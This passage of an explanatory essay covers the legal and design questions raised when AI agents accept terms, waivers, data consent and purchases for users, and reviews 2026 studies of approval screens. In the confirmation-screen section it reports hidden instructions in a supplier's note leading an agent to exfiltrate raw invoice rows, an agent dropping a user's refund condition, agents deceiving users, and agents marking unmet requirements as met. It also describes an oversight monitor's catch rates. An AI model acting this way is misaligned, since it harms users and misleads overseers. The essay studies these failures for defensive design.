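| Date of the first charge | She means to cancel but does so a day late | $14.99 |
| How to cancel | She spends 20 minutes searching and misses the deadline | $24.99, including $10 of her time |
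| No refunds | She cancels just after a payment and expects the money back | $14.99 |
| Watermark | She edits for an hour and can't use the result | $30 of her time |
| Seller's name | She doesn't recognise the charge and spends 20 minutes disputing it with her bank | $10 of her time |
| Immediate access | Nothing, because she can see that the editor works | $0 |

The longer message is easily worth the interruption. Suppose 40% of users would not want the paid plan. Of those, 70% would notice the price in the confirmation and refuse, and the other 30% would notice the charge after three months, when they had paid $44.97. Showing the price then prevents an expected loss of $12.59 per user (0.4 × 0.7 × $44.97). If reading the message takes 30 seconds, it uses 25 cents' worth of the user's time.

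Omissions can be expensive for sellers too. In the US, the FTC can seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation of ROSCA. In the EU, the Court of Justice held in *Sofatutor* (2023) that a consumer normally has one 14-day right to withdraw from a subscription that starts with a free trial. But if the seller did not clearly say that the trial would become a paid plan, the consumer gets a second right to withdraw when the paid period begins.

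Card networks provide another safeguard. Since 2020, Visa has required merchants to send a receipt when a trial begins, even for $0, and a cancellation link at least seven days before the first charge, which for this trial means by December 14. Mastercard sets a window of three to seven days before the charge, which would be December 14 to 18. These messages help only if the user sees them, so an agent that manages her inbox should not file them as routine receipts.

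When the user approves the trial, the agent can also offer to cancel on December 19 unless she has asked to keep the plan. Her silence would then end the subscription rather than start the payments. The agent should first check that cancelling won't trigger a fee, and on December 18 it should ask whether she wants to keep the editor at $14.99 a month.

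## Waivers, health decisions and personal data

A *waiver* is an agreement to give up a legal right, such as the right to sue a gym whose carelessness injures you. A user who pays $14.99 a month for a video editor knows the price and sees the charge on her card statement. When she signs a waiver, she pays nothing that day, and nobody can predict how much it will cost her later. The waiver doesn't appear on any statement, so she may remember it only after an accident.

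The rule of asking the user whenever the expected saving outweighs the interruption works poorly for waivers, because the possible loss is hard to estimate. Some rights also protect people other than their holder. For example, if customers can sue a gym, it has a reason to check its mats, which protects everyone who uses them. For these reasons, the law sets conditions on waiving some rights that it doesn't set on purchases, and it refuses to enforce some waivers at all.

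A user's agent can accept such a term for her, present it for her to accept herself, or stay out of the decision. Lawyers have not settled which role fits which term. Mathews, Radke and colleagues (2026) ask in *Delegating to Machines*, a presentation for privacy professionals, whether some actions should always require a human. Their list includes waivers of legal rights, arbitration clauses, marketing texts and sensitive personal data. They think an AI's click on "I agree" is not automatically invalid, but they call it "a litigation magnet".

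### A statute that defines a valid waiver

The US Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) protects workers aged 40 and over. Employers who dismiss people often offer them extra pay in return for a promise not to sue. In 1990 Congress passed the Older Workers Benefit Protection Act, under which a worker's waiver of age claims counts only if it is "knowing and voluntary". Code of Federal Regulations' *29 CFR § 1625.22* (2013) sets out the minimum conditions. For a worker who is not part of a group layoff, they are:

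1. The agreement uses plain language that she can understand.
2. It refers to the ADEA by name.
3. It covers only claims that already exist when she signs.
4. She gets something of value beyond what the employer already owes her.
5. The employer advises her in writing to consult a lawyer before she signs.
6. She has at least 21 days to consider the final offer.
7. She has 7 days after signing to change her mind, and the agreement takes effect only when they have passed.

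In a group layoff, the 21-day period becomes 45 days, and the employer must also disclose the job titles and ages of the people it selected and the ages of unselected colleagues in the same jobs.

Courts apply these conditions strictly. *Q&A-Understanding Waivers of Discrimination Claims in Employee Severance Agreements*, from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the ADEA, gives examples. In one, workers signed a statement that they had had enough time and opportunity to consult a lawyer, but the waiver failed because the employer had never advised them to consult one. In another, the agreement released age claims but also said that the worker's promise not to sue did not apply to those claims. When he asked what this meant, the company's lawyer declined to explain. The court refused to enforce the agreement because it was not written to be understood.

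An employer can't enforce a defective waiver of age discrimination claims just because the worker kept the money. In *Oubre v. Entergy* (1998), Dolores Oubre had only 14 days to consider her agreement and no time to revoke it, and the document did not mention the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. Entergy argued that she had ratified the agreement by keeping her $6,258 in severance pay, but the Supreme Court let her sue for age discrimination.

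### Why an agent's instant acceptance fails

Suppose an employer emails a 58-year-old worker a final offer at 9:00 on December 7. It will pay her $20,000 more than it owes her if she releases all her claims. She has told her agent to "deal with the HR paperwork", and the agent signs at 9:01. The document itself meets every condition on the list, but the waiver still runs into trouble at each step:

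- **Permission.** "HR paperwork" does not clearly include giving up a right to sue. The employer may reply that the signature came from her account, but the statute asks what she knew, and apparent authority does not answer that.
- **Understanding.** Plain wording helps only if the person who gives up the right reads it. She has not opened the email.
- **Advice.** The employer told her in writing to see a lawyer. The agent signed before she could.
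- **The 21 days.** A worker may sign early, but only if her own decision to shorten the period is knowing and voluntary. She made no such decision.
- **The 7 days.** If the agent's signature counts, this period ends on December 14. An agent that mentions the agreement in a summary on December 15 has used up her chance to revoke it. The parties cannot shorten this period even by agreement, which suggests how much importance Congress gave it.

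A court would very probably refuse to enforce this waiver of age claims. The employer would then have paid $20,000 for nothing, although the court could deduct up to that amount from any damages it awarded her.

The worker could lose too, because the release also covers claims of race and sex discrimination, to which the seven conditions do not apply. The EEOC explains that, for those claims, most courts weigh all the circumstances, including the worker's education, how long she had to consider the release and whether she consulted a lawyer. Some courts make her return the money before she can challenge the waiver. She also lost the chance to ask for more than $20,000.

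The agent should therefore only present such an offer, and she should sign the agreement herself. It can tell her about the offer the same day, explain which claims she would give up, help her find a lawyer and work out the dates. She has until December 28 to consider the offer, and if she signs that day, she can revoke until January 4. The agent can also tell her that no waiver can stop her from filing a discrimination charge with the EEOC.

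### Liability releases for activities

A climbing gym or ski resort usually asks customers to give up injury claims before anyone gets hurt. The Older Workers Benefit Protection Act forbids employers to seek such advance waivers for age discrimination claims, but many US states allow them for recreation, though courts limit them.

The first limit is conspicuousness. In *Dresser Industries v. Page Petroleum* (1993), the Texas Supreme Court held that a release from a party's own negligence must say so specifically and must stand out enough for a reasonable person to notice it. When an agent reads the release for a user, large type doesn't alert her to the warning unless the agent passes it on.

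Courts can also refuse to enforce an *unconscionable* term, which usually means the bargaining was unfair and the result is very one-sided. This argument is often weak against recreational waivers, because a customer who dislikes the terms can climb somewhere else or not at all.

A court can refuse to enforce a release on public policy grounds even if the customer read and understood it. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), a hospital admitted a patient on condition that he release it from liability for negligence. The California Supreme Court held the release invalid, largely because people need hospitals and can't bargain with them. California courts generally enforce releases for recreation, but these have limits too. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), a 14-year-old girl with disabilities had drowned at a city summer camp after her mother signed a release. The same court held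 that the release couldn't cover gross negligence, an extreme departure from ordinary care.

Other places go further. A New York statute voids negligence releases at gyms, pools and similar places that charge for entry. In *Lee v. Brooklyn Boulders* (2017), a state appeals court held that the release signed by a climber was void after she dropped from a wall and landed in a gap between two mats. In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 stops traders from excluding liability for death or injury that their negligence causes.

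An unenforceable release can still do harm, because someone who thinks she has signed away her claim may never call a lawyer. The agent should tell the user where a release is likely to fail and leave the signature to her. Her own signature also protects the gym. If she is injured, the gym will want to show that she knew the risks of climbing, and an agent's signature is poor evidence of that. The agent should not sign for her child or a friend either. US states disagree about whether even a parent can give up a child's claim in advance.

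### Arbitration clauses

An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court, and it often bars customers from suing as a group. US states have much less freedom to restrict these clauses than to restrict liability releases, because the Federal Arbitration Act makes arbitration clauses enforceable except on grounds that would defeat any contract. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the Act overrode a California rule that made many class-action bans unenforceable. A court can still refuse to enforce a clause if it is unconscionable, for example because it makes customers pay high fees, or if the customer had no fair notice of it. UK law is more protective and treats an arbitration clause as automatically unfair to a consumer whose claim is for £5,000 or less.

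A person can be bound by terms that someone else accepted on their phone. Georgia and John McGinty sued Uber after a serious crash in one of its cars in 2022. Uber relied on terms accepted on Georgia's phone two months before the crash. The couple said their 12-year-old daughter had accepted them while ordering food. In 2024 a New Jersey appeals court sent the case to arbitration, regardless of whether the mother or the daughter had agreed. A court could easily take the same view if an AI agent accepted the terms while ordering food.

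These clauses can also reach far beyond the purchase. In 2024 Disney argued that a widower had to arbitrate a claim over his wife's death after a restaurant meal at a Disney resort, partly because he had signed up for a trial of its streaming service. Disney dropped the argument after public criticism, so no court ruled on it.

A user could reasonably give her agent standing permission to accept clauses that cover only disputes about the purchase. The agent should ask for new approval if a clause covers every dispute with the company and its affiliates, or if the service could injure her or holds a large part of her savings. The type of purchase alone is a poor guide, since the McGintys' clause came with a food order.

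Many clauses also let a customer opt out within a fixed period, often 30 days, and keep the service. The agent should look for this right and prepare the opt-out notice, though some companies require the customer to send it herself.

### Consent to the use of personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not require consent for every use of personal data. A gym can store a member's name and payment details because it needs them to carry out the membership contract. Asking her to consent to this would only make the optional uses harder to notice. When a company does rely on consent, the regulation sets six conditions:

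- **Freely given:** she can refuse without suffering for it. Consent is suspect if a company demands it for data that the service doesn't need.
- **Specific:** she agrees to a particular purpose, and separate purposes need separate choices.
- **Informed:** she knows at least who wants the data and why.
- **Unambiguous:** she makes a statement or takes a clear affirmative action. Silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count.
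- **Provable:** the company can demonstrate that she consented.
- **Easy to withdraw:** withdrawing is as easy as consenting was.

Proving consent is a problem for companies that receive it from software. In *Orange Romania* (2020), a phone company's sales staff had ticked the box consenting to copies of customers' identity documents before the customers signed. The EU's Court of Justice held that the signed contracts did not by themselves prove valid consent. The ruling doesn't settle cases where the customer's own agent ticks the box, because that agent acts for the customer and not the company. But the company still has to prove what the customer knew and wanted, and the agent's tick does not show that.

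The regulation does not require the user herself to click. If she tells her agent "let this shop email me about running shoes", she has named the company and the purpose, and the agent can probably pass on valid consent. An instruction such as "accept whatever gets me to the article" is neither specific nor informed.

The GDPR is stricter about data on health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, sexual orientation and a few other subjects. A company that relies on consent to use such data needs *explicit* consent, meaning an express statement. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court of Justice held that details customers enter when they order pharmacy-only medicines online are health data, even if the medicines need no prescription. An agent that buys hay-fever tablets may therefore be handing over health data. Mathews and colleagues doubt that a general authority to "buy groceries"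 extends to consent for sensitive data. The agent should show the user any request for such consent and let her answer it herself.

An agent needs much less care to refuse than to consent, because refusing gives nothing up. California requires businesses to honour a browser signal that opts a user out of the sale of her data. Likewise, an agent can reject optional tracking and marketing everywhere after a single instruction from the user.

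### When a withdrawal arrives too late

A user can withdraw consent from her own agent with one tap, but the agent may already have passed her data to others. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report the conclusions of a workshop of 30 experts. In one example, an agent gives a user's address to a restaurant, the booking fails, and the agent tries another restaurant, but the first still has the address. They also warn that if the user revokes her consent partway through a task, another agent may carry on as if it still applied. These conclusions are expert judgement, and they did not measure how often such problems occur.

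Suppose a user lets her agent describe her back injury to three clinics' booking agents, and one of them forwards the description to an insurer. She then withdraws her consent. Her agent stops sharing at once, but the clinics learn of the withdrawal only if it notifies them, and it may have no record that the insurer received the description. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make the earlier sharing unlawful. A company that erases her data must tell those it passed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

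Some of this is avoidable. The agent could first ask all three clinics for free appointments, then describe the injury only to the one she chooses. It could also attach an expiry time to the permission. If the permission lasts 15 minutes and the other agents follow the expiry time, an agent that never receives notice of the withdrawal stops at 9:15, five minutes after she withdrew. With a 30-day permission, it could continue into the next month. Each agent should also check that the permission is still valid before passing the data on.

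An expiry time on consent cannot recall data that has already been sent. If the user withdraws consent, the agent should tell them exactly who has deleted the data and who has not confirmed: "Two clinics have confirmed that they deleted your details. The third sent them to an insurer at 9:05, and neither that clinic nor the insurer has replied to the deletion request."

Asking for consent at every step would bring back approval fatigue, so Jenkins and colleagues suggest stronger checks for highly sensitive decisions, such as making the user authenticate instead of tapping "yes".

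### Who may decide about health

An adult who can make her own medical decisions is normally the only person who can consent to her treatment. If she can't decide, the decision goes to someone with legal authority to act for her, such as a person she named in a health care power of attorney or a court-appointed guardian. Parents usually decide for young children.

US medical-privacy rules under HIPAA, a 1996 statute, are similar. HHS, the US health department, calls someone with this authority a "personal representative" and requires hospitals and insurers to treat that person as the patient. The authority extends only as far as the law or document that created it. Someone whose power of attorney covers only life support can't agree to the use of the patient's information for marketing. According to the department's archived answer to *May personal representatives access health information*,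 a power of attorney that excludes health decisions gives its holder no power over a living patient's privacy rights. A provider may refuse to recognise a representative it reasonably suspects of abuse.

Software can't be a personal representative, because the rule requires a person with legal authority. An agent also can't have more authority than its user. If a daughter manages only her father's finances, her agent can't authorise the release of his medical records.

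A hospital needs a signed authorisation for many uses of a patient's information outside treatment, payment and its own operations. Under Code of Federal Regulations' *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization is required* (2011), the document must state:

- which information it covers, in specific terms
- who may disclose it, and who may receive it
- each purpose
- an expiry date or event
- that the patient may revoke it in writing, and how
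- whether treatment or benefits depend on signing
- that the recipient may pass the information on, and that the rule may then no longer protect it.

The patient or her personal representative must sign and date the authorisation, and a hospital that asked for it must give the patient a copy. With some exceptions, the hospital can't combine the authorisation with another document or make treatment depend on it. Revoking it does not undo what the hospital has already done in reliance on it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reported in July that other changes to the privacy rule were awaiting approval, so an agent should check the rule's current text before preparing a form.

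The warning about recipients matters when a patient sends her records to her own agent. HIPAA binds health care providers, insurers and the firms that work for them. The supplier of a consumer AI agent is usually none of these, so the supplier's terms and other privacy laws govern the records once the agent has them.

An agent can fill in the form, point out a missing expiry date and remind the patient to revoke it, but she should sign it herself. When the patient is deciding whether to consent to treatment, the agent should only help her understand and prepare.

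### Trials of AI in consent conversations

Helping patients prepare may be worthwhile. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies, most of which only rated AI-written text. A few tested the models with patients. In a randomised trial in Turkey, patients learned about coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, either by asking GPT-3 questions or by getting the usual explanation from a doctor. The GPT-3 group understood the risks significantly better, and both groups were about equally satisfied.

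A Canadian trial randomised men who were considering a vasectomy. Those who used ChatGPT before the appointment had shorter consultations, averaging 7.7 minutes against 10.6. Clinicians also rated their understanding higher, at 8.8 against 6.7. The ratings are weaker evidence than the Turkish result because clinicians can misjudge how well a patient understands.

*ChatGPT's role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty consent process* (Gan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in China that randomised 60 patients awaiting knee replacement, 55 of whom completed it. In one group, staff typed patients' questions into GPT-4, and the surgeon checked and explained the answers. In the other, the surgeon answered alone. On a 21-point scale, anxiety after the consent conversation averaged 10.5 with ChatGPT and 12.8 without. Patients in the ChatGPT group also rated their education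 before surgery higher, at 4.2 out of 5 compared with 3.4. But patients knew which group they were in. Nobody tested what they had understood either, so the lower anxiety doesn't show that they were better informed.

Simplified consent text can also leave out important information. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* describes a Korean study in which a language model edited consent information for liver surgery. The edits made the sentences shorter, but reviewers rated the descriptions of risk lower. None of the studies of documents in the review showed that patients understood more or made better decisions.

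An assistant must also leave some questions to a person. In *RESPECT*, Giorgi, Ryan and Kim (2026) built a chatbot that answers questions from people considering joining a research study. In tests, it correctly refused 97 of 100 questions that it should have refused, such as misleading or ethically inappropriate ones, but answered only about 25 of 36 legitimate questions. A general model working directly from the consent document answered all 36 but refused only 90 of the 100. The researchers have not yet tried the chatbot with real participants.

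For consent, the cautious chatbot is the better starting point if a person promptly answers the questions it declines. Otherwise, someone could be asked to sign with almost a third of their reasonable questions unanswered. These trials used older models, and newer ones may well do better. All the trials tested AI as a way to inform people, and none let it consent for them.

### Splitting up a climbing-gym sign-up

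On December 7, a user in California tells her agent, "Sign me up for Ridgeline Climbing from next Monday." The gym's website has a single "Join now" button. She asked only for the membership, but the text beside the button says that joining means accepting the membership terms, a release of liability, an arbitration clause and offers by text message.

Her agent should separate the four parts and begin with the release. The membership costs $69 a month for at least three months, and the gym lets nobody climb without signing the release. If she paid first and then refused to sign, she could owe $207 for a gym she can't use. The first message could read:

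> **To climb at Ridgeline, you must give up the right to sue if the gym's carelessness injures you.** This would cover an injury from a gap that staff left between two mats. In California you could still sue for gross negligence. I can't sign this for you.
>
> [Read the release and decide] [Don't join]

If the gym were in New York, the message should add that courts there would probably not enforce the release. Once she has decided to sign, the agent can turn to arbitration:

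> **Disputes with Ridgeline, including injury claims, would go to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and you couldn't join a group lawsuit.** You can opt out by email until January 6 and keep your membership. I've drafted the email.
>
> [Accept, then open the opt-out email] [Accept arbitration] [Don't join]

The membership comes next, since she now knows everything that comes with it:

> **Ridgeline membership: $69 a month from December 14, for at least three months ($207).** It then renews every month until you cancel, with 30 days' notice.
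>
> [Join for $69 a month] [Don't join]

The agent need not ask her about the marketing texts if she has already told it to refuse marketing. US Federal Communications Commission rules require written consent for automated marketing texts and bar sellers from making that consent a condition of purchase. Mathews and colleagues consider it an open question whether an agent can give this consent. The agent should decline the texts and tell her, "I turned off offers by text."

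Ridgeline's single button makes this difficult, because pressing it accepts all four parts at once. The agent can ask her about each part separately, but it can't split the gym's form. It should look for a separate setting for the texts, or ask the gym to sign her up without them. If neither works, it should show her the page and explain that joining this way also signs her up for offers. The gym has its own reason to fix the form, because in the EU a single click that gives her no separate choice about marketing would not be valid consent to it.

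The three questions might take her two minutes, and she has to answer them only once, unless the gym changes its terms.

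## Designing a confirmation that people read and understand

A confirmation can contain every fact the law requires and still leave the user unaware of what she approved. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) asked 293 parents to decide whether a child could use a learning app. The parents saw the app's privacy policy and then took a six-question quiz on it. In the three groups where parents could agree regardless of their score, 97.3% of those who got fewer than five answers right agreed to the policy, as did 96.9% of those who got at least five right, so agreement did not show whether a parent had understood the policy.

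An agent's user is in a harder position than these parents, who had the whole policy in front of them. She has usually not seen the pages the agent visited or the choices it made.

### Four screens for the same request

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) call this a cumulative authorization failure in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. It can also happen with purchases. An agent told to book a refundable room might find none, drop that condition, and ask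 ten minutes later to book a room.

In one study, 80 volunteers each used one of four approval screens, with 20 people per screen. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instruction, for a total of 960 decisions. The consequence screen contained the same facts as the full log but combined them in a statement such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows."

| Screen | What it adds to the one above | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
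|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Detailed prompt | Exact file, recipient and other details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | The user's instruction and all earlier steps, in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence screen | No new facts, but one statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

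Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points when people saw the full log instead of the basic prompt, and by another 8.3 points with the consequence screen (from 39 of 120 to 29 of 120). After statistical adjustment, the second drop was 7.9 points, with a plausible range from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The consequence screen may therefore be no better than the log at preventing unsafe approvals, although people decided about five seconds faster with it.

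Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30 whether they saw the log or the consequence screen. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single sentence is too compressed for such cases and that a diagram or a step-by-step explanation might work better.

The extra information also has drawbacks. People took about twice as long with the consequence screen as with the basic prompt, rated the work as more demanding (43 against 27 on a 100-point scale), and refused more legitimate requests (17 of 120, compared with 10).

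The rule for when to ask, p × d × L > c, gives a rough idea of whether the consequence screen is worth the extra time and needless refusals. The chance *d* that the user catches a mistake was 45% with the basic prompt and 76% with the consequence screen. For the nonrefundable $400 ticket that is wrong 2% of the time, asking with the basic prompt prevents an expected loss of $3.60, and the consequence screen prevents $6.07. The extra 17 seconds cost 14 cents at $30 an hour. Users would also refuse about six more correct bookings in every hundred, so the consequence screen is the better choice unless each needless refusal costs more than about $40.

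This estimate probably overstates how well the consequence screen works. The participants knew their job was to review requests, and half of those requests were bad. Someone who sees a bad request once in fifty purchases will probably look less carefully. But the participants were unpaid and were not risking their own money, which may have made them less careful than real buyers. The researchers also did not preregister their analysis plan.

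### Four design principles and a monitor

Hossain and colleagues built the consequence screen on four principles:

1. **Restate the user's intent.** Quote her original instruction word for word, so that she doesn't have to remember it.
2. **Bind the review to the exact action.** Show the actual item and recipient from a trusted record, not from the agent's own description, and check again if they change after she approves.
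3. **Compose the consequence.** Put the combined effect of the action and the relevant earlier steps into one statement.
4. **Keep every claim checkable.** Link the statement to the evidence for it, and show missing evidence as missing.

The experiment only partly separates these principles. For example, the full log added both the user's instruction and the earlier steps, so the results don't show how much the quoted instruction helped by itself.

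The consequence screen also needs a reliable source for its statement. The researchers built a monitor that records what the agent actually does and tracks which data went into which file. In the user study they assumed that the statements were correct, so they tested the monitor separately on 120 unsafe and 120 safe actions. It caught 107 of the unsafe actions (89.2%), missed seven and gave no verdict on six. It wrongly flagged five of the safe actions and gave no verdict on two.

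When the monitor blocked everything it flagged or could not judge, one agent carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 attacks, down from 52, and completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, down from 104. Results for a second agent were similar.

Without the user's own instruction, the monitor caught only 30 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69, and its false alarms tripled. A general warning that an action is "sensitive" is therefore a poor substitute for comparing the action with what the user asked for. The monitor also depended on complete records. When some were missing and it blocked every uncertain case, the agent completed only 76.7% of legitimate tasks. This is a serious limitation for shopping agents, which work on other companies' websites and often can't see what happens on those sites' servers. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to the user with an explanation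 of what is missing.

### Faster checking can bring false confidence

A clear summary can also mislead, because people may trust it instead of checking. Hossain and colleagues did not test what happens when the summary is wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that came closer to testing this. In each, 12 employees of a large technology company checked the work of an agent that browses the web.

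In the first study, the agent tried to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent didn't find the youth price and estimated it instead, and only three of the six participants affected noticed. Participants found the agent's record of its steps repetitive and tiring to review.

The second study compared shorter summaries. People recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions, though they took longer with the lists. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the process looked reasonable. The comparison is weak because the tasks differed between designs, but it makes sense that seeing assumptions helps, since a statement like "I assumed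 you need no visitor passes" gives the user something specific to disagree with.

The third study tested a new design that added the checklist to the full record and linked each item to its evidence. People who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new design and 271 seconds with the ordinary record. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% with the new design and 73% with the ordinary record. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new design, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary record. All these figures are imprecise because the study had so few participants.

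Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think the green check marks may have contributed. The agent put a check mark beside each requirement it believed it had met, even when it was mistaken. In a purchase, a green check mark beside "refundable" could be worse than no mark. The agent should instead quote the seller's cancellation term and link to it.

People can also check a lot without checking the right thing. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the visible tests but contained a hidden fault. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 faults. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

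In 65 of the 71 cases, they did at least one check beyond the required test. But they examined something specific to the task in only 40 cases, and that check exposed the fault in only 35. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Testing a charge together with an equal refund would reveal this, but rerunning the supplied example would not.

The 39% success rate does not apply to shopping, because finding a fault in code takes skill that reading a date does not. But shoppers may well show the same pattern, such as reading the price three times when the mistake is in the dates. A confirmation should therefore direct the user to the part most likely to be wrong, especially anything the agent assumed or changed.

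Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that a final confirmation step alone is not enough, because users need to understand the work well enough to judge it. Yet Zhou and colleagues report that most current agents work from start to finish and leave the user to inspect the result.

### When the website is designed to mislead

Some websites use *dark patterns*, designs that manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether human oversight helps against them. They built 16 mock websites, each with one dark pattern. Twenty-two people did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's Operator agent on the other eight. Participants watched recordings of the agent that they could pause or stop, so the study did not test live supervision.

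Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their results table shows an improvement in ten, no difference in four and a worse result in two. The clearest gain was for harmful settings that the website had selected in advance, which 80% of people avoided when overseeing the agent and 33% avoided alone. Fewer people avoided the trap of information hidden in the page, 33% when overseeing the agent and 20% alone. No one fell for false urgency in either condition.

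Participants often avoided manipulation without recognising it, because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. They noticed fewer manipulative designs when using the agent than when working alone. Several looked only at the item the agent had chosen, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen participants had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

The agent itself offered limited protection. In separate tests, one model noticed a duplicate item in the basket but checked out anyway. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better, but the effect on people's attention could remain even with a much better agent. The confirmation should therefore mention extra items and preselected boxes, and show the main alternatives when there are several reasonable options.

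### Approval fatigue

People learned to click through requests long before AI agents existed. In *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell tested different consent dialogs on about 80,000 users of a privacy tool. People accepted a dialog more readily the more it looked like a standard software licence. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found in *Android Permissions* (2012) that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions screen when they installed an app.

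Design can make a large difference, though. *Alice in Warningland* (2013), by Devdatta Akhawe and Felt, examined millions of browser warnings. Users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only 33% of Firefox's. Some of the gap may reflect differences between the browsers' users, but the results are strong evidence that people don't ignore every warning.

Some users of AI agents stop seeing approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 290 public reports of coding agents that deleted, damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31, the request did not make clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever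 code the file contains. People tend to report harm rather than uneventful use, so these figures don't show how often approval fails.

The two problems probably reinforce each other. A user who gets hundreds of requests in a session, few of which help her decide anything, has little reason to keep reading them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, also found that how closely people watch an agent depends on risk, trust, time and fatigue.

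### Remedies

Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user reviews them together. It interrupts the user earlier only when the agent needs access to sensitive files. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without the system, and users had fewer requests to answer. Similarly, a shopping agent can compare hotels and fill in the booking form without asking, then ask once before payment.

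Fewer requests save time, but they may not make people read the remaining ones more carefully. In Yan's study, people who received 10 requests were no better at blocking overreach than those who received 18. The session took about 11 minutes, so the study did not test what happens after months of requests.

Not every approval in Yan's study was careless. Among people who had to approve everything, 30 of 34 allowed an extra call to the airport, but only seven allowed a public post about their trip. Many probably liked the idea of the call. This is a reason to ask about useful extras instead of treating every departure from the instruction as an error.

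An agent can make routine approvals quick and slow the user down for serious ones. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested warnings on 303 people working with agents that the researchers had manipulated to deceive users. When the screen carried a permanent disclaimer, 2.7% noticed a problem, compared with 17.2% when an alert interrupted them. With the alert, 50% noticed in a web-search task but 15% in a travel-planning task, where checking took much more work. An alert about a hotel's refund term should therefore show the term itself, so the user doesn't have to search for it.

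Timing also matters. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is tentative evidence that a warning at the start of a session may wear off before the purchase.

Doctors sometimes use a method called *teach-back*, in which they ask a patient to explain the treatment in her own words and then correct any misunderstanding. Before a large nonrefundable payment, an agent could similarly have the user restate a key term by asking, "If you cancel, how much do you get back?" It should not just ask the user to type a number already on the screen, because the user can copy it without understanding it.

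The nearest test is Ma and colleagues' quiz. In three of their six groups, parents who failed had to review the material and try again, and could agree only if they passed. Of the 113 who retook the quiz, 75 improved but only 29 passed. This left 84 of the 151 parents in these groups unable to agree. In one of the groups, 44% called the process a burden, compared with 17% of those who saw only the plain policy.

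Six questions are too many for a hotel booking, and a strict pass mark would stop many people from buying things they want. One question about the most important term is more reasonable. If the user gets it wrong, the agent should explain the term again, as a doctor would.

**Delays.** A short delay gives people time to read, but it evidently doesn't ensure that they understand. Ma and colleagues also made some parents spend at least five seconds on each page. In the two groups that read a highlighted policy this way, 31% and 15% passed the quiz on the first attempt, compared with 17% of those who read the plain text. A group that saw a timed slide summary after the policy did best, at 42%, but its advantage over plain text was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

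A cooling-off period of hours or days has a different purpose, which is to give the user time to ask someone for advice or find out that her meeting has moved. None of these studies tested one, and a delay can be expensive if the price rises overnight. For hotels, it is often cheaper for the agent to book a refundable room and ask the user again two days before free cancellation ends.

### Two confirmations for one hotel booking

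On December 7 a user tells her agent: "Book me a hotel in Boston for March 11 to 14, under $200 a night, with free cancellation." The agent finds no room that meets all the conditions, so it drops free cancellation. It then finds a room at $189 a night, or $652 for three nights with tax. A bad confirmation would read:

> I found a lovely hotel in Boston that fits your dates and budget. It has 4.6 stars, and there are only 2 rooms left! Shall I go ahead?
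>
> [Continue] [Not now]

The user has no way to tell from this message that the agent abandoned one of her conditions. A good confirmation puts that first:

> **You asked for free cancellation, but this room has none. If you cancel, you lose $652.**
>
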